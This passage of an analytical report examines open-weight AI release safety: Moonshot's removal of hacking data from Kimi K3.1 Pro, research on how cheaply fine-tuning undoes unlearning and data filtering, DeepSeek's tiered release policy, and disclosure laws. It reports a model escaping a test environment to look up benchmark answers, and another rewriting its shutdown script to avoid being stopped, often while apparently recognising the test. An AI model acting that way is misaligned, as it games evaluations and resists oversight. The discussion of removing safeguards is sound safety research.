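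The new model was much more capable than the first generation. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an independent assessment of general ability, gave it 31 points on an index where Inkling-Small had 13, so the July finding doesn't automatically apply to it. Thinking Machines could still argue that releasing the model added little risk beyond that of existing open models, since PyTorchKR notes that one from DeepSeek scored slightly higher.

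The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing finished. It could still have postponed the release if the testers had found a serious problem. But a week leaves defenders little time to build anything with the model, and the company announced the timetable before it had the testers' results.

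## Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking data before release

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a roughly three-trillion-parameter model, in October 2026 and published its weights on November 4. Before publishing them, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data and measured how much weaker the model became. The released model still produced working attacks on 81% of the software flaws in Moonshot's own test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the full data. No public test appears to show whether fine-tuning would restore the lost ability. Research on much smaller models suggests that it could, often cheaply, although removing data works better when done from the start of training.

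### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3, the company's open-weight model from July, with substantially more post-training (everything a developer does after pretraining). The post-training included reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, and the model improved most in areas such as coding, 3D design and financial research.

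*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws grew steadily, along with its other abilities, as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the hacking gains to security material scattered through the mid-training data (a more selective mix of text and code that developers use between pretraining and reinforcement learning) and to a group of security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

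Maier mentions no change to K3's pretraining data. If Moonshot didn't change that data, K3.1 Pro retained whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, and removing hacking data could only limit what later training added.

At least one other developer also filters this kind of material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists exploit collections, malware source code and practical attack methods among the things the model's developer excluded. That list is narrow, and removing only material openly about attacks leaves in a lot of defensive writing from which a model can learn much the same things. Removing everything about security, however, makes the model worse at protecting software.

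### The exploit test

Each task in Moonshot's test concerns a recently disclosed flaw in software such as Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, or the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. With the software's usual protections on, it must write an exploit, a working attack that makes the program run whatever code the attacker chooses. Each model had three attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once.

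*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for K3 and for a rival open model from DeepSeek. Moonshot also compared its model with GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted OpenAI model that solved every task. All five percentages are multiples of one twenty-first, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. The last column shows how many tasks each score would represent if there were 21.

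| Model | Weights | Solved within three attempts | Tasks out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 100% | 21 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | Not published | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Open | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | Open | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 33.3% | 7 |

Developers rarely publish comparisons of a model with and without the removed data, and Maier is right that this one is worth having. But the filtered build did worse by only two tasks out of 21. If the builds differed on only those two tasks, chance alone would favour the unfiltered build on both one time in four. With 42 tasks and a difference of four, it would do so one time in sixteen. Removing security data plausibly made the model somewhat worse at security, but the test is too small to give a good estimate of how much worse.

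Counting the best of three attempts also affects the size of the gap. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the unfiltered build on about 54%. The released model would then need only four or five attempts to match the unfiltered build's three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and models repeat their mistakes, so the released model would probably need more attempts than that, but an attacker working offline can make many more than five.

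Moonshot has not published the tasks, so outsiders can't repeat the test, check whether the training data contained solutions to these flaws, or read the attempts to see how the model succeeded. The attempts would be especially worth reading because, as Constantin notes, K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

K3's score can be compared with one outside result, from Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. This benchmark measures whether a model can build a complete exploit once it knows about a flaw, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on the benchmark's 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, while the best earlier open-weight model scored 24%. K3 scored about the same on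 Moonshot's in-house test, 33.3%, so that test is probably not unusually easy. A public ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro would help show whether the jump from 33% to 81% is real.

### Why the model could still write exploits

The unfiltered build solved 12 more of the 21 tasks than K3 did. The released model, trained without the security data that Moonshot had identified as the source of the ability, still solved ten more than K3, so most of the improvement must have come from something else in the training.

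The most likely candidate is general coding skill. To write an exploit, a model has to read a large unfamiliar program, work out how it handles an unexpected input, run it, interpret the crash, and change its approach many times without losing track. Fixing an ordinary bug involves most of the same steps. Moonshot's test also supplies the source code and a hint, so the model needs less specialised knowledge of where flaws tend to occur.

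The gpt-oss study supports the same conclusion, since that model failed at hacking mostly because it was generally weak at long tasks. K3.1 Pro received a great deal of reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, which corrects such weaknesses. If a lack of general competence was K3's main limitation, removing security data would leave most of the gain in place, as it did.

The filter may also have missed some hacking data. Ordinary code repositories are full of bug reports, fixes and comments explaining why an earlier version was unsafe, and a filter that removed all of these would remove much of the data that makes a model good at coding. Moonshot's comparison can't separate this explanation from the first one. To do that, the company would have to vary the amount of general coding training while keeping the filter the same.

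### A promise about the frontier

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company adds that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The announcement came about a week after China proposed export controls on AI tools that create malware or find software flaws.

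Despite the word "absolute", this is a judgment about marginal risk relative to the best closed models. It sets no level of hacking ability at which Moonshot would withhold a model, so the permitted level rises as closed models improve. OpenAI was already treating two of its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity in August, so a model can be behind the frontier and still exceed another developer's capability threshold.

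On the published scores, the unfiltered build would also have met this standard, since GPT-5.6 Sol beat it by two tasks. Removing the hacking data made more difference to K3.1 Pro's position among open models, moving it from one task ahead of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to one task behind. Moonshot could have made the stronger claim that its release did not extend what people can do with downloadable models, but its promise doesn't cover that.

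An outside test has since suggested that the release did extend it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model on three simulated company networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the model did about as well as Anthropic's closed model from June, and that no open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The result is compatible with Moonshot's claim to be at least three months behind, but it is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's lead on the in-house test, unless DeepSeek's model is better at writing individual exploits than at attacking a whole network.

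Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, such as organisations with old software that nobody has checked for flaws. This is a real benefit, and some of those organisations can't send their code to an outside company. But the filter somewhat reduces that benefit, because a model that is worse at exploiting a flaw is also likely to be worse at showing a maintainer that the flaw is serious.

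### Has anyone tried to restore the ability?

Moonshot compared two differently trained builds. Its published results don't show that it also fine-tuned the released model on security material to measure how quickly the lost ability came back. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot posted the weights on Hugging Face, so anyone with enough hardware has been able to try this since early November, but no results appear to be public.

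The AI Security Institute's test does not fill the gap. Faisal (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the institute ran Kimi as Moonshot serves it over the internet. The model didn't refuse any tasks, so a helpful-only variant would probably have scored about the same, but the effect of capability training remains unknown.

Moonshot is unusually well placed to measure how much of the lost ability fine-tuning can restore, because it can compare the fine-tuned model with an unfiltered build that includes the security data. Researchers often lack such a comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) makes this point about earlier work on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left the genomes of some viruses out of its training data. Fine-tuning improved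 the model, but without an unfiltered version nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had come back.

However, the 90.5% reflects what the model learned from security data that happened to be in a broad training mix, so it shouldn't be taken as a worst case. An attacker who trained the model on little besides security data might score higher, and better tools could raise the score further. The model's size offers some protection. At half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill about 18 of the chips that can each hold all of gpt-oss-120b. Fine-tuning needs considerably more memory. A casual user can't do it at home, but the attacker OpenAI imagined, with a seven-figure budget, could rent the machines.

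### Hiding an ability or preventing it

Developers have tried two main ways to make dangerous abilities hard to restore. One is to change a model after it has learned a dangerous subject. In *unlearning*, the developer trains the model to lose its knowledge of the subject. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also tries to prevent later fine-tuning from restoring the ability, for example by simulating attacks during training. The other way is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject.

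*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, a 2025 paper by Che and colleagues, tested the first approach. They tried to recover the missing knowledge from models treated with eight unlearning methods, using both cleverly written prompts and changes to the models themselves. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art methods. A model can't learn a science in 16 steps, so the knowledge must still have been in the models after unlearning.

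Che and colleagues also showed that developers can use the success of attacks on a model's weights to predict how well untried prompts would succeed. These predictions usually erred on the side of caution. A short fine-tuning test can therefore warn a developer about prompts that nobody has invented yet. This is useful for hosted models too, but for an open-weight model the test also measures something an attacker can do directly.

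Tamper-resistant training had looked more promising until other researchers repeated the tests. In the 2024 paper *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues re-examined two published methods whose inventors had reported that they withstood fine-tuning. Small changes to the test could make the protection fail, in some cases just a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices made during training). The safeguards had held against the particular attacks their inventors tested, but against few others.

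This result is old and concerns early methods, but the lesson applies to any developer that fine-tunes its model once, sees little improvement and concludes that the ability can't be restored. An attacker can change the settings and try again as often as the budget allows. Casper and colleagues go further, saying that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make the work burdensome.

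### Filtering from the start

The best-known evidence that filtering can do this comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models were trained on all the data, and others on a version with text related to biological threats filtered out. Everything else was the same, so differences between the models could be attributed to the filter.

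The filtered models had much less knowledge of the filtered subject and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were substantially resistant over that range, more than ten times as resistant as models protected by methods applied after pretraining, whose protections tended to fail within a few dozen steps.

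Filtering also required little computing from the developer. Casper and colleagues put it at under 1% of the amount used for training, though the filter removed many harmless documents as well.

Maiwald and colleagues calculate that a run of ten thousand steps takes close to ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. They describe 305 million tokens as the amount needed to *recover* the lost performance, a less flattering description than the original paper's "resistance". An attacker would be adding about 0.06% to the text on which the model originally trained.

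As a crude estimate, the same run would cost about $20,000 for a model as large as Kimi, assuming the price per token rises in proportion to the number of parameters. The real figure could be lower, since a model like K3 uses only some of its parameters at a time, or higher, because large models are awkward to train and might need more data. Either way, computing would be a small part of a seven-figure budget. Maiwald and colleagues add that their own estimate assumes someone already has a suitable data set and knows how to use it, and many attackers may find the data and expertise harder to get than the computing power.

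Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A developer that tests a filtered model without a browser will therefore overestimate how much protection the filter provides. The gpt-oss study avoided this error by letting the biology copy search the web.

### What newer work adds

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might work out the missing material from what remains. Research from 2026 gives some evidence against this. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Such models process sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of text, and biologists use them to predict things like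 how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers left viral proteins out of the pretraining data for some of the models.

The filter had a greater effect on larger models. On one test of predicting mutations, the largest filtered model gained about as much from its size as the unfiltered model for non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that found the same trend in language models, one by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and one by Roland and colleagues on models of up to 5 billion. All of these models are hundreds of times smaller than Kimi.

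Restoring the ability was still cheap. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the missing proteins, performance recovered at every model size. Fine-tuning the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. That is less than half a percent of the compute used to pretrain it, by a standard rule of thumb for estimating training compute. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, which would do little to deter an attacker.

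The cost of recovering the filtered knowledge rose with model size, roughly three- to sixfold between the two largest models. Whether it rises faster than the cost of the original training is unsettled. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a bigger share of their pretraining data to recover on one of the tests, whereas Rathi and Radford had found otherwise. If the share grows with size, filtering could become a reasonable obstacle for very large models. If it stays constant or shrinks, the developer's only advantage is that big models are expensive to train.

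Roland and colleagues worked on an alternative to filtering, in which the developer steers knowledge of a dangerous subject into a small part of the model during training and removes that part before release. This produces two models from one training run, and the developer can keep the complete one for trusted users. A company in Moonshot's position would then be able to help defenders while withholding the ability from everyone else. The method wouldn't prevent an attacker from teaching the released model the subject again.

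### Would filtering last longer for biology than for hacking?

Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence up to March 2026 as showing that the effects of filtering data last longer when the filtering covers an entire field of science or engineering. Filtering works less well against narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, which is closely tied to defending software.

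Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data is probably easier for biology than for hacking. Much of what biologists know is facts about particular organisms that nobody can deduce from general principles, so a model that has never seen them has to get them from another source. Hacking relies more on reasoning about how a program behaves, and a model that writes software well can already do a lot of that. A filter strict enough to prevent this reasoning would also ruin the model's ability to program.

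A model can also practice hacking more easily than laboratory biology. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack worked, so the model can learn by trial and error without worked examples. Checking a biology experiment requires growing something and waiting. An attacker trying to restore a filtered skill therefore depends less on finding the original documents for hacking than for biology.

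The results from Kimi and *Deep Ignorance* fit this account, but they are a weak test of it. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data before pretraining and tested its models with factual questions. Moonshot reportedly filtered only the data for later training stages and tested its model on a task. Either difference could explain why one filter had a large effect and the other a small one. Moonshot's result also shows only how much ability the filter removed, not how hard that ability would be to restore.

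Some evidence points the other way. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use missing facts once they were given them, so filtering out facts may give little protection against someone with a search engine. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini also suggested that halving the biology text in pretraining had made little difference. Hacking, however, was hard to teach to gpt-oss. If hacking depends mostly on general competence, an attacker can't quickly add it to a model that lacks that competence, but this offers little reassurance about K3.1 Pro, which is already good at coding.

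Moonshot could test part of this with the two builds it already has, by fine-tuning the released model on the security data it had removed and recording how much training the model needed to match the unfiltered build. The comparison would need a test large enough to measure a ten-point gap. If the model caught up almost at once, as the unlearned models did in Che and colleagues' study, the removal had left the ability mostly intact but hidden. If it needed a large part of the original security training, then the effect of filtering can last for hacking too, and the distinction between facts and skills matters less than it seems.

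## DeepSeek's release policy: tiers set by comparison with other models

On December 3, 2026, a month after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its rival DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its rules for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models. It can publish a model weaker than the best open-weight model after an ordinary safety assessment, but stronger models also need a check against limits that don't depend on other models. DeepSeek tests models without the filters that protect its hosted service, but it doesn't appear to require adversarial fine-tuning.

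The document was online only briefly. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that the file was gone from DeepSeek's website by December 4. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained why it disappeared or said whether the policy itself has changed. Users had saved copies, and several news outlets had already described the contents in detail.

### Four risk areas and two kinds of release

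The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to sway large numbers of people or a few important decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

According to the most detailed press account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek's testers must answer three questions in each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level.

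The answer to the last question depends on how people will get the model. DeepSeek therefore decides separately whether to offer a model on its website and whether to publish its weights for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

DeepSeek also assigns a separate tier in each risk area and ignores overall benchmark rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible because a model that is mediocre at most things might still be the best open-weight model at hacking. A developer can't publish only the harmless part of a model's weights, so the highest tier in any area effectively determines how DeepSeek handles the whole release.

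### What each tier requires

DeepSeek uses two sets of reference models. One contains the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other contains the world's leading models available only through a service their developer controls.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
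| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier reference models | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | A red-line analysis that finds a sufficient safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

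For example, suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 52. A new model that scores 38 is L1, one that scores 45 is L2, and one that scores 53 is L3.

L2 is wider the further open models trail closed ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. If V4 Pro was close to the best open-weight model at the time, L2 covered roughly eight months of progress. If open models caught up completely, L2 would disappear, and any model that matched the best open one would be L3.

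The choice of test can also change the tier. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's exploit test, which would make it L1 in cybersecurity. But on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, it reached a level that no earlier open-weight model had reached, which would make it at least L2.

A red-line analysis is meant to add an absolute limit to the comparison with other models. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, whatever other models can do. DeepSeek took its approach from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网, the policy has five red lines across the four risk areas and defines them by where the model runs, who or what poses the threat, and what the model makes possible.

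DeepSeek also records how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and what the release adds to the danger, alone and cumulatively. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability. Moonshot's experience suggests that removing an ability may be difficult.

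The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases. This gives testers some protection from pressure to meet a launch date, although the final decision rests with people who work for DeepSeek.

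ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and sets no numerical limits. Each model card must summarise the test results and give DeepSeek's reasons for the release, but DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. A reader could therefore learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient, but not how large it was. Similarly, OpenAI published gpt-oss's scores but not its criteria for High.

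### The test without guardrails

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that before DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, it repeats its tests with its server filters switched off, to test something closer to what outsiders will have. Most press accounts say every model DeepSeek plans to publish must take this test, though 程 lists it as a condition for L2.

Switching off the filters does not remove the refusals the model learned in training, because those are in the weights. None of the press accounts mentions a helpful-only variant, capability training or any other fine-tuning. DeepSeek's testers may do more than the policy requires, but the test as described measures only how the released model behaves without filters.

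A model could therefore get a low tier because it refuses a lot. The model in the invented example at the start scored 5 as released but 52 without its refusals. If the best open-weight model refuses less and scores 40, DeepSeek would place the new model in L1 even though it has more knowledge. Testing with harmless questions mostly avoids this error.

However, harmless questions don't show what capability training would add. Comparing a new model with an existing one partly makes up for this, because an attacker could train either, but the comparison works only if both improve by about the same amount. Suppose the new model scores 39 and the best open one scores 40, and the same training raises the new model to 60 and the open one to 50. DeepSeek would have placed the new model in L1, yet publishing it would give attackers another 10 points. No developer appears to have published a test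 of whether the same training improves rival models equally.

The question of what a model tends to do is also less useful for open weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to. That distinction matters for a hosted model, but fine-tuning can change what a downloaded model is inclined to do.

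The policy offers two ways to take fine-tuning into account. For L2 models, DeepSeek must favour mitigations that keep working after release. Of the measures 程 lists, filtering the pretraining data fits best, since users can ignore licence terms and fine-tuning can remove refusals. The red-line analysis could also treat an attacker who retrains the model as a threat, as Tse and colleagues would expect of any developer. But L1 models don't undergo a red-line analysis, so the ordinary assessment would have to identify any danger from fine-tuning them.

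### Concordia AI's tests of V4 Pro

A week before DeepSeek posted the policy, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside assessment of one of DeepSeek's open-weight models with and without guardrails. DeepSeek had released that version of V4 Pro on August 13, more than three months before the assessment appeared, so the assessment could inform only later decisions.

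DeepSeek commissioned the work from Concordia for a fee agreed in advance. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. These terms were better than METR's when it reviewed the gpt-oss study, because OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published. But Concordia also co-wrote the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, so DeepSeek relied on the same organisation for both its standards and its outside testing.

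The researchers ran 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured dangerous abilities, 13 measured how the model tended to behave, and seven measured how well it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards. The evaluations covered the same areas as DeepSeek's policy but treated biology and chemistry separately. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor, with the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and with OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol.

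Without guardrails, the model broke safety rules much more often. In one set of tests, it was given a task in an environment that contained a script for shutting it down. It rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, compared with 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 80% of the runs without guardrails. The model might behave differently when it believes a situation is real, so the 40% is a poor guide to how often it would rewrite such a script in ordinary use.

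Concordia also attacked the safeguards with prompts that it adapted to the model's responses. These attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but people who download the weights don't get that protection. Stan (2026) notes in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. Many attackers would not need to fine-tune the model to make it comply.

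In cybersecurity, the model can help people find and exploit software flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It had particular trouble with attacks that required many steps, which was also gpt-oss's main weakness.

The biological findings are more worrying. The model beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia concluded that it may lower the knowledge barrier for tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. A year earlier, gpt-oss had stayed below OpenAI's High threshold mainly because it lacked troubleshooting skill. Concordia did not find that the model could help with every stage of developing a biological weapon, and it doesn't say in its summary how far the model exceeded the human baselines. But a developer using OpenAI's reasoning would have to look closely at this result before publishing the weights.

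Concordia found the model's dangerous abilities to be below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. Under DeepSeek's tiers, that would make it L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. But Concordia warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk", because weak safeguards can make a less capable model easier to misuse.

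Concordia's tests also don't estimate the worst case. The researchers used the model through an online interface and report no fine-tuning. They checked the test logs for refusals that could have lowered the ability scores, which makes it less likely that the scores understate the model's existing abilities. But the tests don't show how much an attacker could improve the model with specialist data.

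### How small steps can add up

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have already released, as do Thinking Machines' comparison of Inkling with existing models and Meta's "uniquely enable" test. A series of releases, each a small step beyond the last, can therefore raise the baseline for comparison a long way. Whether that can happen under DeepSeek's policy depends on the tier.

L1 releases can't raise the reference if the scores are accurate. If the best open-weight model scores 40, every L1 model scores less than 40, so the best score stays at 40 however many are released. Scoring errors weaken this guarantee. If a model should score 42 but gets 39 because of a poor test, it would count as L1, and releasing it would raise the true best score from 40 to 42.

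L2 releases can raise the reference even if every score is accurate. Suppose each new model beats the best open one by 3 points, and the best closed model, which starts at 52, improves at the same pace. Every release is then 12 points below the frontier and stays in L2. The last column adds 15 points, the gain from capability training in the example at the start.

| Release | Score as tested | Best closed model | Score after capability training |
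|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 55 | 58 |
| 2 | 46 | 58 | 61 |
| 3 | 49 | 61 | 64 |
| 4 | 52 | 64 | 67 |
| 5 | 55 | 67 | 70 |
| 6 | 58 | 70 | 73 |
| 7 | 61 | 73 | 76 |

If a score of 60 marks an unacceptable level of danger, the seventh release crosses it. An attacker who can carry out the capability training reaches that score with the second release.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2025 that a series of small steps could add up in this way, and recommended looking at absolute risk as well as marginal risk. DeepSeek's red-line analysis does this for L2 and L3 models. If the red line corresponds to a score of 60 and the analysts measure the danger correctly, they will stop the seventh release. If they consider only the model as released, they will act five releases too late to prevent a capable attacker from passing 60.

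The policy explicitly requires a safety margin only for L3. In this example, a 5-point margin would allow the fifth release, which scores 55, and block the sixth, which scores 58. Without a margin, the sixth could go ahead, even though a small measurement error might be hiding a true score already over the red line. The policy would therefore guard less against such errors for models whose scores rise slowly but stay behind the frontier than for models that reach it, even when both are equally close to the red line.

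DeepSeek's record of cumulative contributions could help because, by the sixth release, it should show that the best open score has risen 18 points since the start. That rise is easy to miss when the committee considers only 3 points at each meeting. However, the press accounts don't include any total that would require DeepSeek to stop. Without numerical limits, the committee could also let its idea of acceptable risk shift a little each time by using its last approval as the precedent for the next.

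Other developers' releases also move DeepSeek's reference. Suppose DeepSeek withholds the seventh model because its score of 61 is over the red line, and a rival then publishes one that scores 63. DeepSeek's model is now weaker than the best open-weight model, so it drops from L2 to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, even though its score is still over the red line. DeepSeek could still withhold it under its general rule against unacceptable risks, and publishing it might add little to what attackers already have. To avoid skipping the analysis in such cases, DeepSeek could require it for any model whose own scores come close to a red line, whatever its tier.

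## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union, applied to open weights

DeepSeek wrote its release policy voluntarily and could take it offline a day later without giving a reason. Developers have less freedom under three laws that apply to downloadable models: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027; and the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against model developers since August 2, 2026. The two state laws require large developers to disclose how they set thresholds and to summarise their risk assessments, but don't require anyone to fine-tune a model before releasing it. The EU comes closer to requiring this, through a voluntary code whose signatories must test a model as thoroughly as a likely attacker could.

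### Computing power and revenue

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer does later. A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to disclose how they set thresholds and what their risk assessments found. Smaller ones publish a basic report that includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and the law's civil penalties don't apply to them.

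New York now uses the same two tests. Its governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the law now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

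The EU has no revenue test, and its computing threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as posing systemic risk.

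A developer can try to show that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. This option matters for open-weight models because they usually trail the leaders. If the Commission agrees, the strictest duties no longer apply, even if the model could still help someone make a weapon. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code wrote, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the focus on the most advanced models.

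| | California | New York | EU rules on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In application since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Training computation | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, or designation |
| Revenue | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million for the main duties | No minimum |
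| Exemption for open-source models | None | None | None |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

The EU figures come from *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU has postponed parts of the AI Act this year, but according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), those delays concern high-risk AI systems, such as AI built into regulated products. They don't affect the rules for general-purpose models.

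### Does publishing weights count as a release?

California and New York both define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly covers publishing weights. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. New York's law, set out in the State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 9449* (2026), applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but a download open to New Yorkers would presumably qualify. The law exempts academic research at the state's universities, but not open-source developers.

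The EU's rules apply when a developer first makes a model available on the European market, and the European Commission lists downloads as one way of doing so. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that uploading a model to a public repository counts even if the model is free. The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its technical documentation requirements unless their model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that reached the European market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

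The state laws have a gap for companies that release models in stages. A large developer must publish a risk summary when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Suppose it offers a model online in March and publishes the same weights in June. On a plain reading, it need not publish a second summary in June because the model is neither new nor substantially modified, even though anyone can now retrain it. Thinking Machines planned to release Inkling 2 Small in this order.

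None of the three regimes covers most people who fine-tune a downloaded model. The California and New York laws count someone as a frontier developer only if they themselves use, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The fine-tuning runs in the *Deep Ignorance* and protein-model studies used well under 1% of the original computation. Any legal duty to anticipate what people might do by fine-tuning a model therefore falls on its original developer.

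### What the state laws make a developer publish

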